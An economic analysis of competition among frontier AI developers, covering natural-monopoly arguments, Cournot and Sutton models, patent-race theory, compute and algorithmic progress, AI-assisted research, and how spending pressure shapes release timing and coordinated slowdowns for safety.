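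Suppliers can also help a developer borrow. Augment describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. But all this support depends on continued demand for AI, because a slump that left a developer short of cash would also reduce what Nvidia, Samsung and Amazon could afford to invest in it.

### The argument for a natural monopoly

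The field might stay crowded, because suppliers, parents and tenants all keep weaker developers going. Some scholars instead expect it to shrink, because AI's costs resemble those of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. If a model costs $20 billion to develop and serving every customer costs another $10 billion, one developer can supply the market for $30 billion. Two developers with equally good models would spend $50 billion between them, because both would pay for development.

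The law professor Tejas Narechania made this argument about machine learning in 2022. In 2024, he and Ganesh Sitaraman added that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model and attract still more users. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who research the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

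Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a high fixed cost produces a monopoly only if it is large relative to the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost around $1 billion to train, against perhaps $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users and $13 billion in revenue. They also argue that user data now matters little, because developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. This depends on engineers building good problems, not on how many people use the product.

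The second point is stronger than the first. Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion figure leaves out most of the research that goes into a model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on compute for developing models as on compute for serving customers, so most of that spending was a fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib also point out that customers who find Claude better for one task and ChatGPT for another may pay for both, so more than one developer could survive even if a single developer would be cheaper.

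### Why a larger market may not hold more developers

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a growing market may not make room for more firms. Growth would make room for more AI developers if their number depended only on the ratio of fixed costs to sales, as it does in Sutton's simplest model. In that model, customers spend S a year in total, every firm pays the same fixed cost, F, to take part, and the market holds √(S/F) firms. With a fixed cost of $5 billion, there is room for five firms at $125 billion of sales and ten at $500 billion.

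The result changes if firms can spend more to make a better product. A larger market then increases the reward for having the best one, so the firms already there raise their spending, and newcomers have to match it. In a large market, the number of firms, N, settles where

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending to make its product 1% more valuable to customers. The formula does not depend on the size of the market. If γ is 4, the market has room for 3.7 firms, so three in practice. If sales quadruple, the market still has room for only three, and each spends four times as much on improving its product.

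Nobody has measured γ for AI. Performance rises slowly with training compute, which suggests that γ is high and more developers can survive. At γ = 16, nearly ten could. But customers who use models for programming will switch for a small improvement, so even a slow rise in performance may be worth a lot to them. This suggests a lower γ and fewer developers.

### Amodei's three or four firms

Dario Amodei told Patel that he expected AI to end up like cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" companies, because few others would have both the money and the skill to enter. He used the economic model of Cournot competition to explain why those companies would stay profitable.

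In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. Selling more lowers the price of everything a firm sells, so each firm holds back a little, which keeps the price above the cost of production when there are only a few firms. If customers spend a fixed total, the gross margin with N firms is 1/N of the price, or half with two firms, a third with three and a quarter with four.

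A firm with a positive gross margin can still lose money, because its gross profit has to cover research. Combining Cournot's model with Sutton's shows how much would be left after that. If N firms share yearly sales of S, each earns a gross profit of S/N², and its most profitable research budget is 2S(N − 1)²/(γN³). The table uses an S of $300 billion and a γ of 4.

| Developers | Gross margin | Gross profit each, $ billion | Research each, $ billion | Profit each, $ billion |
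|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 3 | 33% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 25% | 19 | 21 | −2 |
| 5 | 20% | 12 | 19 | −7 |

In this example, three developers make money, but a fourth would make all of them unprofitable. Amodei made the same point about a newcomer with $100 billion to invest, which would mainly lower everyone's margins. His forecast therefore requires both Cournot competition and that unprofitable firms leave or stay out, but companies such as Meta may be willing to lose money for years.

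The example also treats the developers as identical and their models as interchangeable. Amodei thinks models differ more than cloud services do, which would leave room for higher margins or another firm. He also raised the possibility that AI models could build other AI models by themselves, which would undermine his forecast because the skill needed to enter the industry would no longer be scarce. Patel added that few technologies seem to spread as fast as methods for training AI, which suggests that it may be hard to keep new firms out even before then.

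### Followers a few months behind

Goldstein and Salib base much of their argument on fast followers, developers that match the frontier some months later at a fraction of the cost. They argue that open-weight developers consistently catch up to the frontier in about six months, so a leader can charge high prices for its best model only briefly.

Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2024. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while V3's final training run cost a little over $5 million. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, not six. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, waiting 21 months would lower GPT-4's cost to about $16 million, but waiting six months would save only about 40%.

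A follower can save more by accepting a slightly weaker model. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a hundred times as much, a model 90% as good as the leader's needs about half the compute. Training it six months later costs about 30% of what the leader paid. If the leader spent $10 billion, the follower still needs about $3 billion.

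A developer that has fallen behind can save money by training its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Huxiu relays a report that xAI spent months training its coding model on Claude's output, and that after Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Distillation works only while another developer is ahead, and that developer can make it harder.

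The six-month figure comes from a November 2024 magazine article, but it has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. In mid-2026, *The Warring States Period* judged that Chinese open-weight models matched American developers' mid-range models, not their best. The strongest open-weight models were still some months behind at the end of the year.

Even a six-month lag is long in this market, because a typical frontier version on OpenRouter loses three-quarters of its share within about six months of release. By the time a follower matches it, the leader has often collected most of the revenue from that version and is selling a newer one. The follower limits what anyone can charge for older capabilities, while the leaders compete mainly with each other for customers who want the newest.

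Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why followers may never close the gap. When training becomes more efficient, more companies can afford a given level of performance, but the biggest spender also gets a better model for its money. Its lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling where customers gain nothing from a better model. Translation may already be close to that ceiling, but programming is not. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders have increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

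Followers also have to cover their own costs, and one that gives its model away can hold down prices across the market without earning enough to train its next model. *The Warring States Period* predicts that Chinese developers will begin closing their models or charging the companies that host them. Western customers might not trust a Chinese developer's own service with their data, so a developer that closes its models could lose much of its foreign use. Models already released would remain available but fall further behind each month.

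### The mergers that didn't happen

Forecasters have several times expected the field to shrink. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, written in 2025, says that a year earlier the cost of training had seemed to leave five "finalists": OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. A forum post from about the same time, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, counted about a dozen major companies and said only two or three might be left within two years. It suggested that xAI might join Meta and Anthropic might end up with Google.

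One reply to the post argued that the cost of future training systems, possibly $200 billion or more each, would not necessarily force companies to merge. If AI was successful enough to justify that much spending, each company could raise the money by itself, and if it wasn't, the companies would pause building larger systems. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly raised money on their own. The one large merger combined xAI with SpaceX, which served as a source of money and was not a rival AI developer.

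By 2025 Sequoia was describing a new group of entrants, including DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which claimed that talented researchers mattered more than the largest data centres. That November, Axios wrote that the giants might still buy up promising start-ups that lacked resources. This was partly right, in that larger rivals hired some of the start-ups' leaders. Meta had already hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, and in January 2026 two of Thinking Machines' founders returned to OpenAI.

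In mid-2026 *The Warring States Period* counted ten developers working at large scale: five American, four Chinese, and Mistral in France. The essay says that a year earlier its author had expected profits to concentrate around OpenAI, Anthropic and a few established companies, and had underestimated how much investors would give challengers. It does not conclude that entry has become easy, because the challengers had rich parent companies or had raised billions.

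Ten developers can survive without all competing for the same customers. The three largest on OpenRouter took about 80% of its revenue, much as Amodei's forecast would suggest, while the rest relied on parent companies, investors, their home markets or rental income. The merger forecasts were wrong about how many companies would stay in business, but came closer on how many would earn most of the money.

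### What a rival's exit is worth

A developer that drives out a rival gains only the resulting increase in its own profit, and only until someone takes the rival's place. In the table above, going from four developers to three raises each survivor's yearly profit by about $13 billion, from a small loss to $11 billion. A developer that had lost $20 billion a year to force the exit would need about 18 months of that added profit to recover each year's losses. The other two survivors would gain the same amount without having taken those losses.

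A fourth developer would lose money in this example, so a newcomer that needed to make a profit would stay away and the gain could last. But the rival would have been losing money too, and might have left anyway.

Going from three developers to two is worth much more, about $45 billion a year to each survivor. But a third developer could then expect to earn $11 billion a year, so another company would have reason to enter. Each survivor would gain $90 billion if the replacement took two years to arrive, but only about $23 billion if it took six months, perhaps because it had hired the failed company's researchers and rented its chips.

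Followers take some of the sales, which reduces every amount in the table proportionally. If open-weight models could do half the work, the profit from driving out a fourth developer would fall from $13 billion a year to less than $7 billion. If someone bought the failed company and kept training its models, there would be no gain.

The field in late 2026 is also more crowded than in any of these examples. Going from five developers to four would reduce each survivor's annual loss by only about $5 billion, and all four would still be losing money.

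## How competitive spending changes the speed of AI progress

Driving a rival out of a crowded field would earn the surviving developers little, but it might affect how soon better AI models arrive. The rival would stop doing research, and the survivors would have less reason to hurry. Economists have studied these effects since the 1970s in models of patent races, in which several firms try to make the same discovery and the first to succeed gets the patent.

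### Does a rival make a developer spend more?

In the model in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays once, at the start. The more it pays, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given year, though each extra dollar eventually adds less. Loury found that as the number of rivals grows, each firm spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

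In a reply, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the model so that firms pay a small amount to enter and then a yearly amount until one succeeds. With this change, each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows.

When a firm pays upfront, a new rival lowers its chance of winning without reducing its bill, so the firm cuts back. When it pays by the year, a new rival also lowers its expected bill by shortening the time it expects to pay. A firm on its own can work slowly to save money and lose only time, but with rivals it may also lose the prize.

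The table applies both models to a hypothetical prize of $200 billion and a 10% interest rate. Spending $16 billion gives a developer a success rate of 20% a year, and spending four times as much doubles that rate. There is no entry fee.

| Developers | Loury: single payment each, $ billion | Average wait, years | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending each, $ billion | Average wait, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
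| 1 | 21 | 4.4 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.0 | 14 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 21 | 1.5 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.2 | 19 | 1.1 |

In Loury's version, spending per developer starts to fall only when the third one arrives, since a lone developer has nobody to beat.

AI developers pay in both ways. Multi-year compute commitments resemble Loury's single payment, while salaries and short-term rentals resemble Lee and Wilde's ongoing payments. In either case, losing a developer lengthens the wait. In this example, going from four developers to three adds three to six months, and going from two to one adds between two and just over four years.

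### When one developer falls behind

Neither model is really a race, because a firm's past research doesn't improve its chances today, so no firm can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models firms that can build up progress. In one version, each firm chooses every period between taking one step towards the discovery and taking two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

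When two firms are level and close enough to the finish, both take the expensive double steps. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, because the leader can always respond in time to stay ahead. The leader then slows to the cheaper pace.

Suppose a discovery is worth $200 billion and is eight steps away. In each six-month period, a developer can take one step for $10 billion or two for $24 billion. If two developers start level, they finish in two years, and each spends $96 billion for an even chance of winning the $200 billion. If one starts two steps further back, it drops out immediately, and the other takes four years and spends $80 billion. A developer that bankrupted an equal rival at the start would therefore double the time to the discovery.

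The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of taking the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so a lucky follower can complete the first stage before the leader. Or the leader may learn of the follower's progress too late to respond. Both are plausible in AI, where developers keep their methods secret and the lead changed hands several times in 2025 and 2026. A developer that is some months behind therefore has more reason to continue than the eight-step example implies.

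Other models differ on how much the leader relaxes. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect the rival does have ends after the first stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress is uncertain. There, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports a similar result for a two-stage race.

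Participants in laboratory experiments follow these predictions only loosely. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when tied and that leaders invested more than followers, as the theory predicts. But in an earlier experiment reported under the same title, *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

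A leading AI developer is also less able to slow down than a company that has won a patent. Its customers soon switch to newer models, so it has to keep improving as long as any rival can catch up. If one of ten developers failed, the others would probably continue at much the same speed. Progress would be more likely to slow if only one developer could still afford to train leading models.

### What the money buys

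Spending on research speeds up progress more directly than other competitive spending does. Price cuts cost Anthropic an estimated $600 million in revenue, enough to pay for about an eighth of its research compute in an average quarter earlier in the year. Customers gained from the lower prices, but Anthropic had less to spend on research, unless the cuts brought in enough new business to make up for the lost revenue.

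Money can improve AI models by paying for larger training runs, more experiments, researchers, and the AI agents that help them. Better models then bring in revenue, which pays for more of each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one economic model and collects the estimates needed to measure them.

The compute used to train notable models has reportedly grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Methods have improved too, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. One estimate is that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the improvement at about tenfold a year.

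The two kinds of growth multiply, so they can be compared by counting doublings. Growth in training runs of 4.5 times a year is about 2.2 doublings. A threefold improvement in methods adds 1.6 doublings, and a tenfold improvement adds 3.3. On these figures, larger training runs directly account for 40% to 58% of progress, and better methods account for the rest.

Some estimates of progress in methods are much higher because they measure how cheaply a follower can catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate doesn't measure how fast the leader advances, because the leader has to find its improvements before followers can copy them.

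Developing better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and unreleased models used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a small model but cuts it by 90% for a large one. If a developer using that method moves from small models to large ones, its saving grows from twofold to tenfold without any further invention.

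Two algorithmic changes whose benefits grow with computing power produced an estimated 88% of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that performance would have risen much less if computing power had not grown.

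This may overstate what would happen if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that save compute at that size.

### What a doubled budget achieves

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

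Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much of this growth in time horizon came from compute. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with very different amounts of compute but nearly identical methods. The time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. The same exponent fitted both families well over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, with some sign of weaker returns at the top of that range.

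An exponent below one means diminishing returns. Suppose a $10 billion training run produces a model with a ten-hour time horizon, and the developer keeps its methods the same.

| Training run, $ billion | Time horizon, hours |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 46 | 20 |
| 212 | 40 |

Each doubling of the time horizon costs 4.6 times as much as the one before. A developer that spends $20 billion on a training run to match a rival, instead of $10 billion, gets a model that can handle tasks that are about 37% longer.

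A developer could match the gain from doubling its training compute by waiting two or three months, because compute and methods together normally improve by 3.8 to 5.5 doublings a year. If the developer also doubles its experiments and gives them time to produce better methods, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies a gain of about five and a half months.

A rival that provokes a single burst of spending therefore brings progress forward by a few months. If the rival instead makes everyone raise their budgets faster every year, the gain grows over time.

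### AI that does the research

Developers also spend money on AI agents that do part of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that the people who write Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of their working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

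If recursive self-improvement were strong enough, progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive for this to happen.

To estimate the actual figure, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers at the start of that period, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and engineers probably overestimate the benefit. Progress was therefore not yet accelerating on its own. However, the researchers think the effect is growing, and developers have since released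 stronger models.

Even below the threshold, AI help makes spending matter more. At 9% a point, the same model implies that this help would eventually more than double the effect of any other change in research effort, whether an increase or a cut.

AI may help with some parts of AI development more than others. If it can make only half the work of training cheaper, making that half free would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to make progress come in spurts that fade until AI can help with the remaining work. They also think AI may improve at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, well before it improves as much at other work.

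Automated research has not made money less important, because a developer needs compute both to run research agents and to test the agents' ideas. It gives an advantage to developers that can use a strong model internally before they sell it, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) noted about Anthropic's Mythos.

### New chips or somebody else's

The supply of AI chips and powered data centres is nearly fixed in any one year, so a developer that buys more is mostly outbidding someone else.

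If one AI developer outbids another for compute, the total amount of AI compute stays the same, but the best available model can still improve. Suppose two leading developers have equal compute and one outbids the other for half of the other's supply. The winner then has 50% more compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, its next model can handle tasks about 20% longer than it otherwise could have, while the loser's can handle tasks about 27% shorter.

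Ruining a rival could therefore speed up progress at the frontier at first. A developer that took over all of an equal rival's compute would double its own, which is equivalent to about five and a half months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. But if the lack of close competition then led it to grow its compute only threefold a year, after about 20 months it would have no more compute than if the rival had survived. After that it would have less, and the gap would widen each year.

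AI spending can also hurt buyers outside AI. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and this demand has made laptops and phones more expensive. Diverting memory from phones does increase AI compute, at least until there is little left to divert.

Much of the growth since 2022 came from diverting production in this way. When ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Second Thoughts calculates that the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between early 2022 and the spring of 2026. By then, demand was growing faster than supply, and rents for four-year-old chips were rising.

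Over several years, high prices and large orders lead suppliers to build new factories and power stations. Competitive spending then adds compute that would not otherwise have existed. A chip factory can also outlast the company that paid for it, as Elpida's did. But suppliers will build only if they believe the demand will last, and local opposition can stop even funded projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026.

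The supply of computing power was already growing more slowly than the largest training runs had been. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in the world's stock of AI chips at 3.3-fold a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. Training runs can grow 4.5-fold a year only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. Better software and hardware design relieves some of the shortage. In the same year, the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, nearly twice as fast as raw compute, which let developers serve more customers with the chips they had.

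### If budgets stop growing

A gigawatt of AI compute costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract. A developer with revenue of $100 billion could afford about five gigawatts for training and inference together, leaving $25 billion to $50 billion for everything else. Meta and Google could sustain the same scale from their other income. But if the trend of 2022 to 2026 continued, a leading developer would need about five gigawatts in 2028 for a single training system. A developer whose revenue stopped growing at $100 billion would have perhaps half that much compute for training, and its compute would then grow only as chips improved.

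Anthropic's annualised revenue was already about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its growth would have to stop very soon for $100 billion to be its limit, even though assuming revenue that high would once have been optimistic.

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, and its budget then levels off. If the same money buys 40% more compute each year, the developer's compute would grow by only 40% a year. How much progress would slow depends on whether methods can keep improving without more compute.

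| Assumption about methods | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| They improve only in proportion to the growth of compute | 22% |
| They keep improving threefold a year | 55% |
| They keep improving tenfold a year | 69% |

The first row follows Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that research on methods depends only on compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they also included researchers, and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing at its usual rate, the growth of the time horizon fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

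They applied this rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which its compute would grow rapidly until about 2028 and then more slowly. On the old trend, models would complete month-long tasks 50% of the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. If the models had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the work toward them falls after the slowdown begins. If progress drops to half speed at the end of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 arrives one year late, and a milestone due at the end of 2032 arrives four years late.

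OpenAI has since raised its spending plans considerably, so these dates are probably too late even if the rule is right. The rule also assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving methods without more compute. But if the weaker returns in the largest models are real, the delays would be longer, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimated delay for a week-long task would grow from two years to seven.

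The estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year is also uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from about twofold to 37-fold.

### Cheap chips after a crash

A reader commenting on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a collapse in funding would mainly hurt cloud companies, whose data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. AI developers, by contrast, can cut training and research quickly. The chips would remain, and the surplus would make compute cheap for anyone still doing research.

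If a developer halves its research budget and compute rents fall by 70%, it can rent about two-thirds more compute than before. Weak customer demand would also free chips for research, as in Amodei's $100 billion example.

A crash could also move research towards companies that had ordered less compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe pre-crash prices under most of their contracts. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that some of the remaining researchers would look for new designs that need less data and compute, since investors would no longer be pressing them for products.

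Cheap compute would also be temporary. The author expects it to last at least as long as the chips, which is about three years. If nobody ordered replacements in that time, compute would become scarce again as the chips wore out, and new factories would take years to build.

The more serious danger is that slow progress and weak funding could reinforce each other. As another reader describes it, models might stop improving quickly, leading investors to withdraw and developers to cut costs, which would slow improvement even more. The same loop speeds up progress when better models bring in more money.

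### Progress brought forward

Some people think racing mainly brings forward progress that would have happened later. After 2022, AI drew on limited supplies of spare chip production, digital text and investors' savings. Using them faster would bring better models sooner but leave less for later years.

In one hypothetical path, developers race, and their compute grows 4.5-fold a year for two years and then only 1.4-fold a year. In another, they don't race, and it grows 2.5-fold every year. Racing gets them to 20 times their starting compute after two years, about 15 months sooner than they would otherwise reach it. But after four years, they have about 40 times their starting compute on either path.

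The comparison assumes that racing doesn't affect how much compute the world can eventually build. Racing raises that amount if early spending brings new factories or better products, but could lower it if the spending ends in bankruptcies that make chip suppliers afraid to expand.

The opposing view is that customers now pay for the growth in compute, so it could continue even if investors lose patience. To keep compute growing 4.5-fold a year while chips provide 40% more compute per dollar each year, a developer has to raise its budget about 3.2-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold, so sales could pay for nearly all of the budget increase if they kept growing at those rates.

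The evidence for this view is much stronger for Anthropic, which took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, than for OpenAI, whose revenue covers less than half of its spending that year. But if OpenAI's investors refused to provide more money, the effect would be limited as long as its revenue grew as forecast. OpenAI expects to spend about $145 billion in 2027 and to bring in $105 billion in revenue. If it could spend only that revenue, and could cut its research compute in the same proportion as its total spending, it would fall about two and a half months behind its plan. If revenue also stayed at $35 billion, the setback would be about eleven months, and its compute would grow only slowly after that.

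Other developers would continue in either case, and some would hire OpenAI's researchers or rent its chips, so frontier progress would be delayed less than OpenAI's own work. A slump in customers' spending would cause a longer delay because it would reduce every developer's revenue at once.

Revenue cannot sustain the present pace for long either. If Anthropic's sales grew 3.2-fold every year from their level in the third quarter of 2026, they would reach about $2.2 trillion a year by late 2029, far more than any company's sales today. Second Thoughts forecasts that by about 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip production, after which compute can grow only as fast as companies build new chip factories. Progress therefore seems likely to slow around the end of the decade even if no developer runs out of money, unless AI can by then improve its own methods fast enough to make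 up for the slower growth in compute.

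## Whether the spending race makes developers release sooner or wait

A developer that has trained a better model can release it at once, test it for longer, or keep it for its own researchers. Heavy spending on compute affects this choice because the developer has to pay for it whether or not the model is on sale. The spending also affects whether rivals can manage pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier progress so that safety work can catch up.

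### Reasons to release and reasons to hold back

| Consideration | Favours | If the developer is short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bills fall due | Release | Stronger |
| Investors want to see progress | Release | Stronger |
| Customers leave for rivals' newer models | Release | Stronger |
| Testing and launching a model cost money | Waiting | Stronger |
| People might misuse the model, or sue over it | Waiting | Weaker |
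| Rivals can train their own models on its answers | Waiting | About the same |
| The developer's researchers could use the same compute | Waiting | Weaker |

The risk of lawsuits matters less to a poor company because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn $500 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A developer that could pay for the damage would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would wait. A developer worth only $20 billion would expect to lose $200 million, so it would release the model early.

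Internal use is valuable but brings in no immediate revenue. In Dario Amodei's $100 billion example, a developer that gives $1 billion of compute to its researchers instead of its customers gives up $3 billion of revenue. The research may be worth it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so a year's work takes about seven months. Anthropic can afford to wait for such gains to pay off, but a developer with eleven months of cash may need the $3 billion first.

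A shortage of money mostly pushes a developer to release a finished model early, but it may force the developer to postpone training an unfinished one.

### Why rivals take turns in the lead

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how quickly models lose revenue on OpenRouter, also worked out how two equal developers would time their releases. Their game is based on how customers respond to a better model. A leading developer has about 27% of the market when it is level with its rivals, 46% when it is ahead by about three and a half months of progress, and 14% when it is behind by the same amount.

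A developer that spent half its time ahead and half behind would average 30%, more than it would get by always staying level with its rival. Each developer therefore prefers jumping ahead, or letting its model age for a while, to matching its rival step by step.

In the game, research advances steadily, and every month each developer chooses between releasing a model that uses the latest research and continuing to sell its old one. Each release has a fixed cost. A developer that responds immediately to a rival's release can only match the rival's model. If it waits, it can release a better one, but its old model loses customers in the meantime. The more a release costs, the longer a developer waits, because it needs a bigger gain in market share to earn the money back.

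| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Releases a year by each developer | Typical wait after the rival's release | Changes of lead a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month | 12 |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 2 months | 8 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | – | – |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months | 2.4 |

A developer takes the lead with each release and holds it until its rival's next release. When a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's, so the game never settles into a pattern.

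OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If they were the two developers in the game, each would release a model every three months if a release cost $650 million (0.6% of that revenue), and every eight months if it cost $4.3 billion (4%). So if a spending race raises the cost of a model faster than revenue grows, releases become less frequent and each one is a bigger step. If revenue grows as fast as the cost, the interval stays the same.

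Real developers don't avoid each other's release dates, although the game predicts that they would. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within hours of each other. This may have been a coincidence, because comparable models come out more often than once every two weeks. But a developer that responds to a rival's release within days must have had a model nearly ready, so a rival's release can lead a developer to stop waiting.

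The lead also alternates less evenly in practice than in the game. First place in weekly revenue on OpenRouter changed hands eleven times in a little over two years, but Anthropic held it in most weeks. The game leaves out reputation and assumes both developers can always pay for the next release. A developer that could not pay would miss its turn and keep losing share.

### What a six-week delay costs

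In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A delay like this can waste compute and lose customers.

Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, or about $4.6 billion every six weeks. A six-week delay would waste that much only if every chip stood idle. But customers keep using the existing models, and researchers can use the chips reserved for training to run smaller experiments or safety tests. If half of the compute was meant for training, and the experiments and tests are worth 80% as much as the training, the delay wastes about $460 million.

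The loss of customers is also smaller than it first appears. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier version loses about 7% of its remaining revenue share each week, or about a third in six weeks. But that rate is for a single version, and a developer usually has others to sell. If a developer with 27% of the market released nothing new, the decay formula gives a loss of about a fifth, and customers with long contracts would leave more slowly. A delay in pretraining might not delay the next release, because developers often build several versions on the same pretrained model.

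If a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue for six weeks, it would lose about $1.6 billion in sales at its third-quarter pace, or about $1 billion in gross profit at a 60% margin. Anthropic had raised or kept about $264 billion, so it could easily afford this. The same delay would cost OpenAI about $600 million in gross profit, less than it burns in a week. The greater danger for OpenAI would be that investors took the delay as a sign of trouble while it was trying to complete a funding round.

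These estimates are upper limits only if the developer eventually makes up the lost time. If every later model also came out six weeks late, the developer's share would settle at about 21% instead of 27%. A developer of Anthropic's size would lose roughly $15 billion in revenue each year.

### When companies slow down to protect themselves

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to take the lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit might still slow down together without the government making them.

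In the model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research and institutions also advance, at a steady but slower speed, and the level of capability they can handle at any moment is called the safety threshold. If the more capable company passes this threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster, which may grow as capabilities move further beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

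Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profit at a rate of 60% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40% a year. If both companies race, each one's profit grows at 20% a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies slow down to match it, their profits grow at 10% a year and they face no risk. For simplicity, assume the risk is the same however far past the threshold they go.

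| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 30% | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 30% | Only pacing |

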